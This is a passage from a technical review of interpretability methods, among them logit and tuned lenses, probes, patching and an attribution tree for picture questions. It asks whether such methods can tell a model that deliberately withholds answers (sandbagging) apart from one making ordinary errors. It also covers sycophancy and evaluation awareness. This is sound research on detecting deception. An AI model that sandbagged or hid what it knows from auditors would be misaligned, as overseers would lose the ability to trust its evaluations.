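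They sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject ("France"). If the right answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary at any layer, they assumed the model had retrieved it and classed the error as an extraction failure. Otherwise they classed it as an enrichment failure.

| Model | Failures of enrichment | Failures of extraction |
|---|---|---|
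| Llama-2 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The cutoff is generous. For Llama-2, an answer counts as "retrieved" if it ranks in the top 1 percent, or 320 tokens, in any one of 32 layers. If ranks were random and independent across layers, an answer would still pass about 28 percent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{32}$), so some of the "retrieved" answers were probably never available in any useful sense.

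The two kinds of failure do differ in other ways. When the researchers swapped single activations between the original run and a run in which random noise had brought out the right answer, lower-layer MLPs mattered most for failures of enrichment and upper-layer attention for failures of extraction. In failures of extraction, the subject was also more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. These errors resemble the invented case in which a link between Mercury and "shortest" outweighs the fact about Jupiter. They were also easier to correct with noise, which failed to bring out the right answer 45 percent of the time, against 86 percent for failures of enrichment. Uncertainty was a poor guide to the kind of failure. The averages show slightly more uncertainty in failures of extraction, although Yu and colleagues describe the models as less certain in failures of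 enrichment.

These shares limit how much a failure of extraction could reveal about motive. The models had no apparent reason to fail on purpose, so the table gives rates for ordinary errors. Even if every withheld answer looked like a failure of extraction, the likelihood ratio for withholding would be no more than 1/0.779, or about 1.3, in Llama-2, and 1/0.327, or about 3.1, in GPT-J. A failure of extraction would then raise a 1 percent chance that the model withheld the answer to about 1.3 percent in Llama-2 and 3 percent in GPT-J.

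Researchers have not settled on this map of factual errors. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* (2024) reports experiments that disabled attention layers, and associates hallucination with both the front and the tail of the model. More recent work suggests that an error that appears in late layers can have an earlier cause. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason through long problems in writing. It found "processing" attention heads, mostly in shallow to middle layers, which prepare the information, and "answer-writing" heads, mostly in middle to deep layers, which add the answer to the residual stream. In one model on one task, six of the ten strongest answer-writing heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. The errors came from particular processing heads that boosted a wrong line of reasoning, and switching off a single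 one often restored the right prediction. A logit lens would show the wrong answer emerging in later layers that were working normally on bad input.

### A tree of tests for questions about pictures

When a question is about a picture, a model can also fail by not recognizing what the picture shows. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied this in four vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes along with the text. The questions required a fact not visible in the picture and came from two datasets, PopVQA, which covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and iNaturalist, which covers plants and animals. The researchers removed questions that any of the models could answer with a blank white image in place of the picture,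 leaving 4,863 items from PopVQA and 2,116 from iNaturalist.

They then sorted each model's results with up to four questions, arranged as an "attribution tree":

1. Does the model recognize the thing in the picture? It must say yes to the right name and no to three wrong names of the same type. A model that flipped a coin each time would pass once in sixteen tries.
2. If it does not, is the picture at fault? The datasets were not meant to include poor pictures, so the researchers made some. They took pictures that the model had recognized and blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded them until it no longer did.
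3. If the model recognizes the thing, does it answer the original question correctly? A separate language model compares its answer with a reference answer.
4. If it does not, does it succeed when the question names the thing? The picture stays in place, but the model no longer has to identify anything.

The tree has five outcomes. Each kind of failure has its own remedy.

| Outcome | What the tests found | Remedy |
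|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | The model recognized the original picture but not the degraded one | Repair the picture |
| Unknown entity | The model did not recognize the original picture | Supply a name and short description |
| Unknown fact | The model recognized the thing but answered wrongly, even when the question named it | Supply relevant facts |
| Unrecallable fact | The model recognized the thing but answered correctly only when the question named it | Rewrite the question to include the name |
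| Success | The model recognized the thing and answered correctly | None |

One picture shows a Pale Tussock Moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. When the researchers asked where the insect was native to, a model answered the East Coast of North America, but it then agreed that the insect was a Pale Tussock Moth. If it also rejects three wrong names, it passes the recognition test, and the failure came after recognition. The remaining test is to ask, by name, where the Pale Tussock Moth is native to. If the model answers "Europe and Asia", the original error is classed as an unrecallable fact. If it answers "North America", the error is classed as an unknown fact.

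A model's error about the Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, shows a failure at an earlier point. The model placed the palace in Beijing and, in the recognition test, called it the Forbidden City. The Forbidden City is in Beijing, so the model seems to have recalled a correct fact about the wrong building. This counts as an "unknown entity" outcome.

No model succeeded on more than 20.8 percent of iNaturalist items or 34.9 percent of PopVQA items. Unknown facts accounted for 50.7 to 63.8 percent of iNaturalist items, depending on the model, and about 37 percent of PopVQA items. Unrecallable facts made up 13 to 21 percent of items on both datasets. The share of unknown entities varied more, from 6 to 26 percent.

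Having sorted the errors without using the model's layers, Vo and colleagues next trained a probe for each of the four questions to predict the test result from the model's internal state before it began its answer. They scored the probes by PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones. A perfect detector scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of cases that are positive, so chance level differs between tests. The table gives the best average result for each question.

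| What the probe had to tell apart | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Unknown entity or degraded picture | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe may have scored 97.0 simply by detecting the degradation that the researchers had added. The last row matters most for telling "could not" from "did not", because it compares a model that lacks a fact with one that has it but fails to use it. The probe barely beat chance there, and in three of the four models it did worse than the best of several ordinary measures of uncertainty taken from finished answers.

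Even the small advantage is uncertain. A different probe, which read the state at the end of the image, averaged 33.2 on the same test. A random score near 50 implies an even balance of cases, and a fully reversed ranking of such a set would score about 31. Either that probe ranked the cases almost completely backwards, or the two figures come from different mixes of cases.

When the researchers trained probes on single layers, the eighth layer from the end usually worked best or close to it. Probes that combined four late layers did better still, so the signals are spread over several layers rather than confined to one.

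The probes were still useful for choosing a remedy. The researchers used them to predict the outcome for each item, had GPT-5 supply the matching help, and reran the original model. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 6.3 to 45.6 percent for Qwen3-VL on iNaturalist. In most cases, the largest part of the gain came from items the probes had labeled unknown facts, for which GPT-5 supplied facts. Relevant facts would help a model that lacks them whether or not the diagnosis came from its layers, so the gain is weak evidence that the diagnoses were accurate.

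### Recognizing the picture too late

The order of a model's layers may explain why it cannot recall some facts it knows. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposed this explanation for text questions that need two steps, such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?" The model has to identify the inventor before it can recall the mother, but the layers that store facts about people come early. If the model identifies the inventor only in a later layer, the computation has already passed those early layers and cannot go back. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that text models often fail such questions even when they know both facts. Questions about pictures create the same problem, because the model must identify what a picture shows before it can recall facts about it.

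In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) created PopVQA to measure this. They asked, for example, who Robin Williams's spouse was, once using his name and once using his photograph, and counted only questions about people and things the model could identify from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3 percent of questions correctly with the name and 27.6 percent with the picture. When asked about a relative, the models often named the person in the picture instead, as if they had run out of layers after identifying the face.

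To find when identification happens, the researchers replaced LLaVA's internal state for one picture with its state for another, one layer at a time. For swaps up to layer 14, LLaVA always named the subject of the second picture, even when a company logo had replaced an athlete. It began to name the original subject only for swaps around layer 20, past the middle of the model, so the identity reached the rest of the computation late.

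Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with the text models they were built on, again using only pictures that the models had identified. Eleven recalled facts less well from pictures than their text models did from text. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for instance, had an accuracy of 23 percent, compared with 41 percent for its text model. In three LLaVA models, probes could not reliably read what a picture showed until the middle to late layers. They could read it from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy.

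The researchers then tried to repair the LLaVA models. They ran the text model on the name, saved the outputs of its early MLPs, and copied them into the vision-language model. This recovered 35 percent of the lost accuracy on average. Copying the same outputs into random positions recovered 16 percent, so the choice of position explains only part of the effect. Having a model describe the picture in writing before answering also helped, since the name then enters the early layers as text. Pixtral-Large's accuracy rose from 56 to 71 percent, close to its text model's 72.

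Lateness can't be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues divided the things two models could identify into those identifiable from the first few layers and those that took longer. Accuracy fell no less for the early group, by 18.2 points against 15.4 in one model and 18.3 against 17.0 in the other. The information may exist early but not reach the words of the question in time. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two models that recognize things early, are also among the four that Vo and colleagues tested, and in each of the four, at least 13 percent of items were facts the model couldn't recall.

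The gap persists in newer models, though missing facts can account for more errors. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B named the subject of 35 and 47 percent of pictures in two tests but answered only 6 and 11 percent of questions correctly from the picture. Giving the model the subject's name raised those figures only to 8 and 14 percent.

A model that fails to recall a fact it has stored can look from the outside as if it is withholding that fact, because it recognizes the picture and still answers wrongly. It also counts as capable under the definition Shah and colleagues used in 2022, since slightly rewording the prompt brings out the right answer. But this error can happen without any goal that favors it, when the model recognizes the picture in too late a layer to recall the fact.

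### Where a withheld answer would go

Vo and colleagues call their five outcomes operational diagnostics, not causal ground truth. They note that a model might pass the recognition test but represent the thing too coarsely to answer the question. The labels record how the model behaved in the tests, and the probes learned to predict those labels. A better probe would predict the test results more accurately, but it could not correct a label that gives the wrong cause.

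The tests also assume that the model is trying to answer, and the tree has no branch for an unwilling model. If a model hid the moth's native range under every wording of the question, the tests would class the range as an unknown fact. If it hid the range only when the question included no name, perhaps because that wording resembled an exam, they would class it as an unrecallable fact. A model trained not to identify people from photographs could fail the recognition test, and the tests would then class a celebrity it could have named as an unknown entity. Yu and colleagues' scheme has the same gap. It would class a withheld answer as an extraction failure if the lens found the answer at the subject's position, and as an enrichment failure if it did not.

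An error that survives the matched remedy is weak evidence that the model was unwilling to answer, even if the remedy supplied the missing fact. In the picture experiments, accuracy after the remedies was only 40 to 64 percent, and models with no apparent reason to fail often stayed wrong. The probes may have indicated the wrong remedy, GPT-5 may have made a mistake, or the model may have been unable to use what it received.

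## Ordinary errors in which the right answer is readable inside the model

Late suppression is evidence of withholding only if it is less common when a model has no reason to withhold anything. Several researchers have looked inside models that were miscounting letters, relying on a false description or using a word despite instructions to avoid it. None gave the models a motive to withhold the answer, so their work shows what the layers look like during ordinary errors. But few report how often late suppression appears, and some of what they call suppression may come from how they measured it.

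### Miscounted letters

Datta and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, did about as well as guessing, and most versions further trained to follow instructions answered around 40 percent correctly. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts.

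Probes could still read the right count at the last token of the word, with more than 80 percent accuracy in most layers of every model. Accuracy was above 90 percent for single tokens in the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B. It fell below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, so some of the information was lost by then.

Datta and colleagues report that the count was readable whether the model's answer was right or wrong. They give no separate rate for wrong answers, but a rough lower bound follows from their other figures. Suppose a probe gets about 80 percent of words right and the model gets about two thirds wrong. Even if all the probe's mistakes fell on words the model got wrong, the probe would still read the right count in about 70 percent of the model's errors. Finding a readable right answer could then multiply the odds that the model withheld it by at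 most about 1.4 (1/0.7).

To find where the right count lost, the researchers applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers and measured the gap between the answer the model gave and the right one:

$$\Delta_p = p_{\text{given}} - p_{\text{right}}.$$

The gap grew mostly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened it by about 4 percentage points, the attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed much the same pattern. Activation patching also identified an attention head in Qwen2.5-3B that worked against the right count. Datta and colleagues place this head in layer 32 and call that the final layer, but the model has 36 layers, so the head may not be in the layers where the lens showed the gap growing most.

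The measurements support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that "negative circuits" in the late layers actively push the right count down. Because the researchers selected wrong answers, the wrong answer had to lead the right count at the output. If the lens gives every count very little probability in the early layers, as it often does, that lead starts near zero and has to grow somewhere. The selection doesn't explain why it grew so late. But Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly every prompt, so the late layers may simply favor a default answer, whether or not it is correct. When the right count is 1, a late push toward "1" helps the right answer. The lens curves cover only wrong answers, so they can't distinguish this from suppression of the right count.

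The models also may not have counted anything. A word's vector may contain information about its spelling, and a probe trained to count p's could learn to compute the count from that information, even if the model itself never does.

Datta and colleagues did not compare their probes with others trained on random labels. They explain in an appendix that this check, called a control task, guards against memorization, which they already rule out by using different words for training and testing. They add that a token's identity number does not reveal its spelling, so the probe has to use information from the model's vectors. These points address memorization well, but the probe could still be doing the counting itself. Probing for letters the prompt does not ask about would help. If the number of p's in "apple" is just as readable when the question is about a's, the probe is reading the word's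 spelling rather than an answer the model has prepared.

### False descriptions and other people's opinions

*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar pattern in both right and wrong answers. The researchers showed vision-language models a picture with a text that contradicted it, such as a red car and a sentence calling the car blue. Many models answer "blue". They built 5,969 questions about properties such as color, number and position, each with one text that agreed with the picture and one that contradicted it. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all five attempts when the text agreed. This was meant to exclude failures of vision, though a model could pass by reading the answer in the text.

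At each layer they compared the probability of the answer in the picture with that of the answer in the text:

$$M^{(l)} = \log \frac{p^{(l)}_{\text{picture}}}{p^{(l)}_{\text{text}}}.$$

When LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the false text, $M$ was positive on average in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The researchers then compared the average of $M$ before and after the layer where each prediction changed most abruptly. The average moved toward the text in 85 percent of the errors. It moved toward the picture or held steady in 89 percent of the cases where the model resisted the false text, and in 91 percent of the cases where the text was true.

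A shift toward the text was almost eight times as common in the errors as in the right answers that the model gave despite a false text, so it separates wrong answers from right ones quite well. But it is weak evidence about motive, because 85 percent of ordinary errors also show it. Even if every withheld answer showed the shift, the likelihood ratio for withholding would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. It might be more informative to check whether the right answer was ever ahead, since $M$ can move toward the text even if it never was.

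Following the text may not be a failure of ability, since a model trained to be helpful may have learned to take what users write at face value. Sycophancy, in which a model gives an answer because the user seems to favor it, is similarly hard to classify. A model that answers correctly when nobody has expressed an opinion has the information. When it instead gives the wrong answer the user favors, the error comes from a disposition to agree, which training may have rewarded, and a user who wanted the truth does not get it. That fits the definition of a goal failure, though the model need not be hiding an ability or trying to mislead anyone.

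A model's earlier view can also remain readable after it conforms to other models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), language-model agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise they had started from. The researchers read Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with lenses at the last token of the prompt, just before the agent's answer. A retained premise with a contrary answer would be expected if the agent went along with the group without being persuaded, but also if the majority's view prevailed in the computation and the earlier premise was left over.

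Changing the user's stated opinion is a better test of why a model erred than looking for the right answer in its layers. Suppose a user says that Mercury has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system, and the model agrees, although the right answer is Jupiter. If the user says Venus instead, a sycophantic model should switch to Venus. A model with a stray association between Mercury and "shortest" should be more likely to stay with Mercury, and a sandbagging model could give any answer except Jupiter.

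### Forbidden words

Sometimes the user's request calls for suppression in the late layers. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied prompts that forbid their one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France with an instruction not to say "Paris". The model errs on these prompts by giving the forbidden word.

Rana wrote 2,500 such prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. With the prohibition in place, Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all. The model used the forbidden word in 5 percent of samples when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44 percent when it was at least 0.8. A logistic curve describes the trend:

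$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}.$$

The curve rises from about 5 percent at $P_0 = 0$ to about 45 percent at $P_0 = 1$, although individual prompts vary widely around it.

For the layer analysis, Rana sorted the prompts by the model's most likely answer, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability up to layer 21, after which failures and successes diverged. Among prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the word's probability in the successes peaked around layer 25, then fell to an average of 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the prohibition. In the failures, it kept rising and reached 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the prohibition.

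Both parts of the last layer contributed to the difference. Its MLP raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while its attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2. Rana confirmed that the late layers matter by patching, replacing the state at the answer position with the state from a run without the prohibition. Patching layers 0 to 17 changed almost nothing. In successes, patching the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38, which undid much of the suppression. In failures, patching the late layers lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the prohibition had on average made the forbidden word more likely.

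The successes therefore show late suppression in a model that is doing what it was asked. The word "Paris", which the model would normally say, gains probability in the late layers and is then suppressed. An investigator who saw only the layers could mistake this for the model hiding a known answer on its own initiative, when in a sense it is hiding the answer at the user's request.

Rana also tested whether certain signs could explain the failures, and counted how often each appeared in successes. The first version of the paper did not include this comparison.

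| Sign | Failures | Successes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prohibition made the word more probable | 27.2% | 12.8% | 2.1 |
| The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% | 0.97 |

The attention sign is present in nine out of ten failures, but it is slightly more common when the model obeys, so its presence doesn't explain the failures. The probability sign is informative, but it is missing from most failures. In 40 percent of failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, and in another third it changed the probability little. All these results come from one model giving one-word answers.

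### A wrong preference that later layers correct

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found models that favor the wrong answer in the middle layers and then give the right one. Anyone who takes a right answer in the middle layers as what a model "really" knows should treat these wrong answers the same way.

Deng used 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one element, such as a negation, which reverses the right answer. An invented pair in this style is "The shop is open" and "The shop is not open", followed by a question with the possible answers "yes" and "no". For each context, the logit lens gives a margin $m^{(l)}$, the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" at layer $l$. Deng subtracted one margin from the other:

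$$D^{(l)} = m^{(l)}_{\text{open}} - m^{(l)}_{\text{not open}}.$$

The subtraction removes any general preference for one of the two words. If a model answers both questions correctly, $D$ is positive at the output. If $D$ is negative in a middle layer, the model's preference at that depth is reversed. Deng calls this the wrong-dip and looked for it between 25 and 90 percent of the way through the layers.

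The dip appeared across 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, even though they answered at least 97 percent of the pairs correctly. To check that the lens had not produced the dip, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt, and the models then tended to produce the wrong word. The late layers were correcting the answers that had started out wrong. When Deng switched off what the last 15 percent of the layers added to the residual stream, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 98 to 95 percent. Among the third of the pairs with the deepest dips, 11 percent changed from right to wrong, while none did among the third with the shallowest. On a second task, tracking who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3 and 3.4 percent.

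The wrong answer in these models' middle layers is more naturally explained as an unfinished computation than as a belief the models hid by answering correctly. A middle layer might favor the answer that the main words of the prompt suggest, before later layers have taken the "not" into account. A right answer in the middle layers of a failing run could be provisional in the same way. Inferring that the model knew the right answer because it was readable therefore requires a reason to treat the earlier state as the model's considered view and the later one as a departure from it.

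The size of the dip depends on the model and the measurement method. Using the copied states, Deng found that instruction tuning deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters but made it slightly shallower in Llama-3-8B. In Llama, the raw logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while the copied states gave 0.023. Deng warns that the lens can overstate a family's dip thirtyfold. A late-suppression rate measured with the lens in one family may therefore be a poor baseline for another.

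### Signals of error that don't prevent the error

A model's internal state can also contain evidence of an error even when its answer shows no sign of one. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and inserted mistakes into earlier steps presented as the model's own, such as adding one to a result, multiplying it by ten, or using the wrong unit. The model then had to continue from the faulty step. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

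Their probes classified whether the earlier steps contained a mistake, not what the right answer was. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen faulty case above a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe for every model scored above 0.98. When the researchers tested whether the same probe could predict which mistakes would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right, the scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.53.

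| Model | Detecting the mistake | Predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The models' text gave almost no sign that anything was wrong. None of the 258 outputs from each model expressed doubt without extended reasoning, and 1 or 2 percent did with it.

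Goel and colleagues claim only that information about the mistakes is decodable, although the title suggests that the models knew about them and kept quiet. Part of that information may be superficial. When the probe read the last token, its score was exactly 0.5 before the first layer and rose by about 0.4 after that layer alone. One layer can hardly check several steps of arithmetic, so the probe may have been picking up something unusual about the altered numbers. But probes trained on four kinds of mistake detected the fifth with scores above 0.91, which is evidence against a cue specific to one kind. The failure to predict spoiled answers is also less certain than the table suggests, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, so few answers could go from right to wrong.

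Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a signal more closely tied to what a model does next. They cite earlier research by Orgad and others showing that models' activations carry information about the quality of their answers that often conflicts with the confidence they express. In their own main experiment, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. It accepted 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

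The researchers trained a probe on the model's state at the line break immediately after its first answer, when it had processed the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals, such as stated confidence. So the model's evaluation of its answer was largely in place before the request to check it.

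Recognizing an error is easier than correcting it. When the model rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always changed it, but most of the replacements were also wrong, so accuracy rose only from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. The probe somewhat predicted which revisions would succeed (AUROC 0.614), while the outward signals did no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where a person who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

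Such a signal doesn't show that the model decided to err. The line break comes after the answer, so the evaluation found there can't have caused the model to choose that answer. In the arithmetic experiment, the signal came before the answer, but it was just as strong when the model went on to answer correctly. To support a claim that the model withheld the right answer, an internal error signal would have to arise before the answer, identify the right answer or at least the wrong one, and make the wrong one more likely.

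### What different lenses can miss

The logit lens can also miss a right answer. *MechLens* (Gao, 2026) checked whether the correct answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, appeared among the lens's ten most probable tokens at any layer before the last. The table gives the share of correct answers that never appeared there.

| Model | Never in the top ten before the last layer |
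|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.1% |

Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" in the final layers. But the answers counted as late include some that never reach the top ten, even at the output, and Qwen2.5-7B preferred the correct option on only 22 percent of these questions. The model may therefore lack some of this supposedly late knowledge. Timing also varied by subject in Qwen, where answers to questions about logical falsehoods typically appeared around layer 22 of 28, while answers about history never appeared before the last layer. If a model withheld a fact that becomes visible only at the end, the lens might not show the right answer in earlier layers, and the error would look like ignorance.

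*Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) applied the lens to ten models from seven families on the same test. In the curves it examines, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed very low until a certain layer, then began rising together. This does not fit the idea that the right answer generally appears first and a wrong one then overtakes it. But the curves are averages, so they could hide late suppression on particular questions. The patterns also varied between families. A method meant to improve answers by contrasting early and late layers helped the first Llama model but did little for most others.

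The logit lens reads only the form that the output step uses, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts evidence that the model's encoding drifts from layer to layer. The lens is unreliable in early layers, favors some tokens over others, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens tries to correct the drift by training a translation for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$, so that the middle state predicts the model's final output as well as possible:

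$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big).$$

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, so it may show the wrong answer at a layer where the right one still leads, which is a problem for studying late suppression. Deng saw a related effect, in which the wrong-dip shrank with a tuned lens trained on material like the test pairs and returned with one trained on general text. In Gao's experiment, the choice of lens hardly mattered. The tuned lens gave 85.7 percent for Qwen, and the logit lens gave 85.9 percent.

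Anthropic's researchers proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the work behind the company's claim that Claude has an internal workspace. Their lens measures what a middle state tends to cause. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which here records how much a small change in each number of the middle state would change each number of the final state. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ in the text, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

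$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(J_l h^{(l)})\big).$$

If $J_l$ left the state unchanged, this would be the ordinary logit lens. The result is a list of words that the state would, on average across many contexts, dispose the model to say now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the planet example, finding "Jupiter" on the list would show that the model was disposed to mention Jupiter at some point, but not that it had settled on Jupiter as the answer.

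The J-lens works mainly with concepts that correspond to single tokens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they turn into predictions of the next word. It may also need larger models. In an informal test on two small versions of GPT-2, the J-lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at 33 of 34 layers. It also did worse on tokens further ahead, which it should be better at finding. That test used at most 150 prompts to fit the J-lens, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to models like Claude.

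The choice of words to look for can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the J-lens to a specially trained model's state just before a reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. The median AUROC over four tests was 0.531, barely above chance, with Anthropic's way of scoring the words, and 0.717 with a longer list of words. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, accepts the main claims about the workspace but expects the J-lens to be a useful, limited tool for model forensics, such as generating hypotheses about strange behavior during an audit.

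## Testing a suspected layer by changing it

Lenses and probes can find information that a model does not use, so investigators also change the internal state and watch the output. Kumaran and colleagues used both approaches to study how Gemma 3 27B judges its own trivia answers. Their probes could predict the model's later judgment from two positions shortly after the answer. But copying activations from a normal run into those positions in a corrupted run did not restore the judgment, and removing the activations there did not impair it.

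Interventions can mislead too. Copying normal activations into the line break right after the answer restored about 74 percent of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Removing the activations there had no detectable effect, probably because the last token of the answer carried the same information. An investigator who tried only removal would have wrongly concluded that the line break can't carry this information.

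### Components that compensate

The effect of removing a component is especially hard to interpret because other parts of the model partly compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair noisy and attributed part of it to normalization, which rescales the remaining signal. On average, the rescaling alone made up for about 30 percent of an attention head's direct effect.

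A newer explanation is that the compensating components were active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements true or false and kept only pairs of statements that the models judged correctly. In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for about half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Between these limits, the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

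$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core in normal operation. Weakening the core also weakens this opposition, which looks like a backup switching on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope and 52 of those were counterweights, though the researchers had picked components whose output favored or disfavored words for truth and falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked.

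Late suppression of the right answer can come from a counterweight, a component that pushes against the right answer even when the model gives it. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B lowered the right verdict's margin by 2.1 in runs that the model got right. An investigator who found a neuron like this in a failing run could easily mistake it for the cause of the failure, or for a mechanism that hides answers.

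Patching can also produce an effect through a route the model was not using. This can happen when researchers replace only one direction of the internal state instead of the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction made of two perpendicular parts:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

The disconnected part differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect the output, while the dormant part could affect the output but hardly differs between the prompts. Patching along $v$ lets the difference in the disconnected part activate the dormant part, so the answer changes even though neither part explains the model's original behavior. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends comparing the result with that of patching the whole state at the same place. If patching a learned direction has a larger effect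 than patching the whole state, the network is probably not producing that effect by itself.

### Three meanings of "the responsible layer"

Even a sound intervention answers only one of several questions about where an error is. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, gave models school math problems damaged by typos, scanning errors, homophones and the like. They measured each layer's responsibility for the resulting failures in three ways:

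- **Sensitivity** is how far the damage moves the layer's state, calculated as $1 - \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}}, \bar{h}_{\text{damaged}})$, where each $\bar{h}$ is the state averaged over the positions in the text.
- **Causality** is the share of failed problems that the model gets right after researchers copy in that layer's state from the undamaged problem.
- **Repair** is the gain in accuracy on damaged problems from an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights, placed in a five-layer window around that layer.

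The table compares how these measures rank the layers. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank them identically, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. The second column is a check on the patching. It gives the share of failures that disappeared when the researchers replaced the state at every layer, and this share should be close to 100 percent.

| Model | All layers replaced | Sensitivity and causality | Sensitivity and repair | Causality and repair |
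|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 | −0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 | 0.63 | −0.64 |
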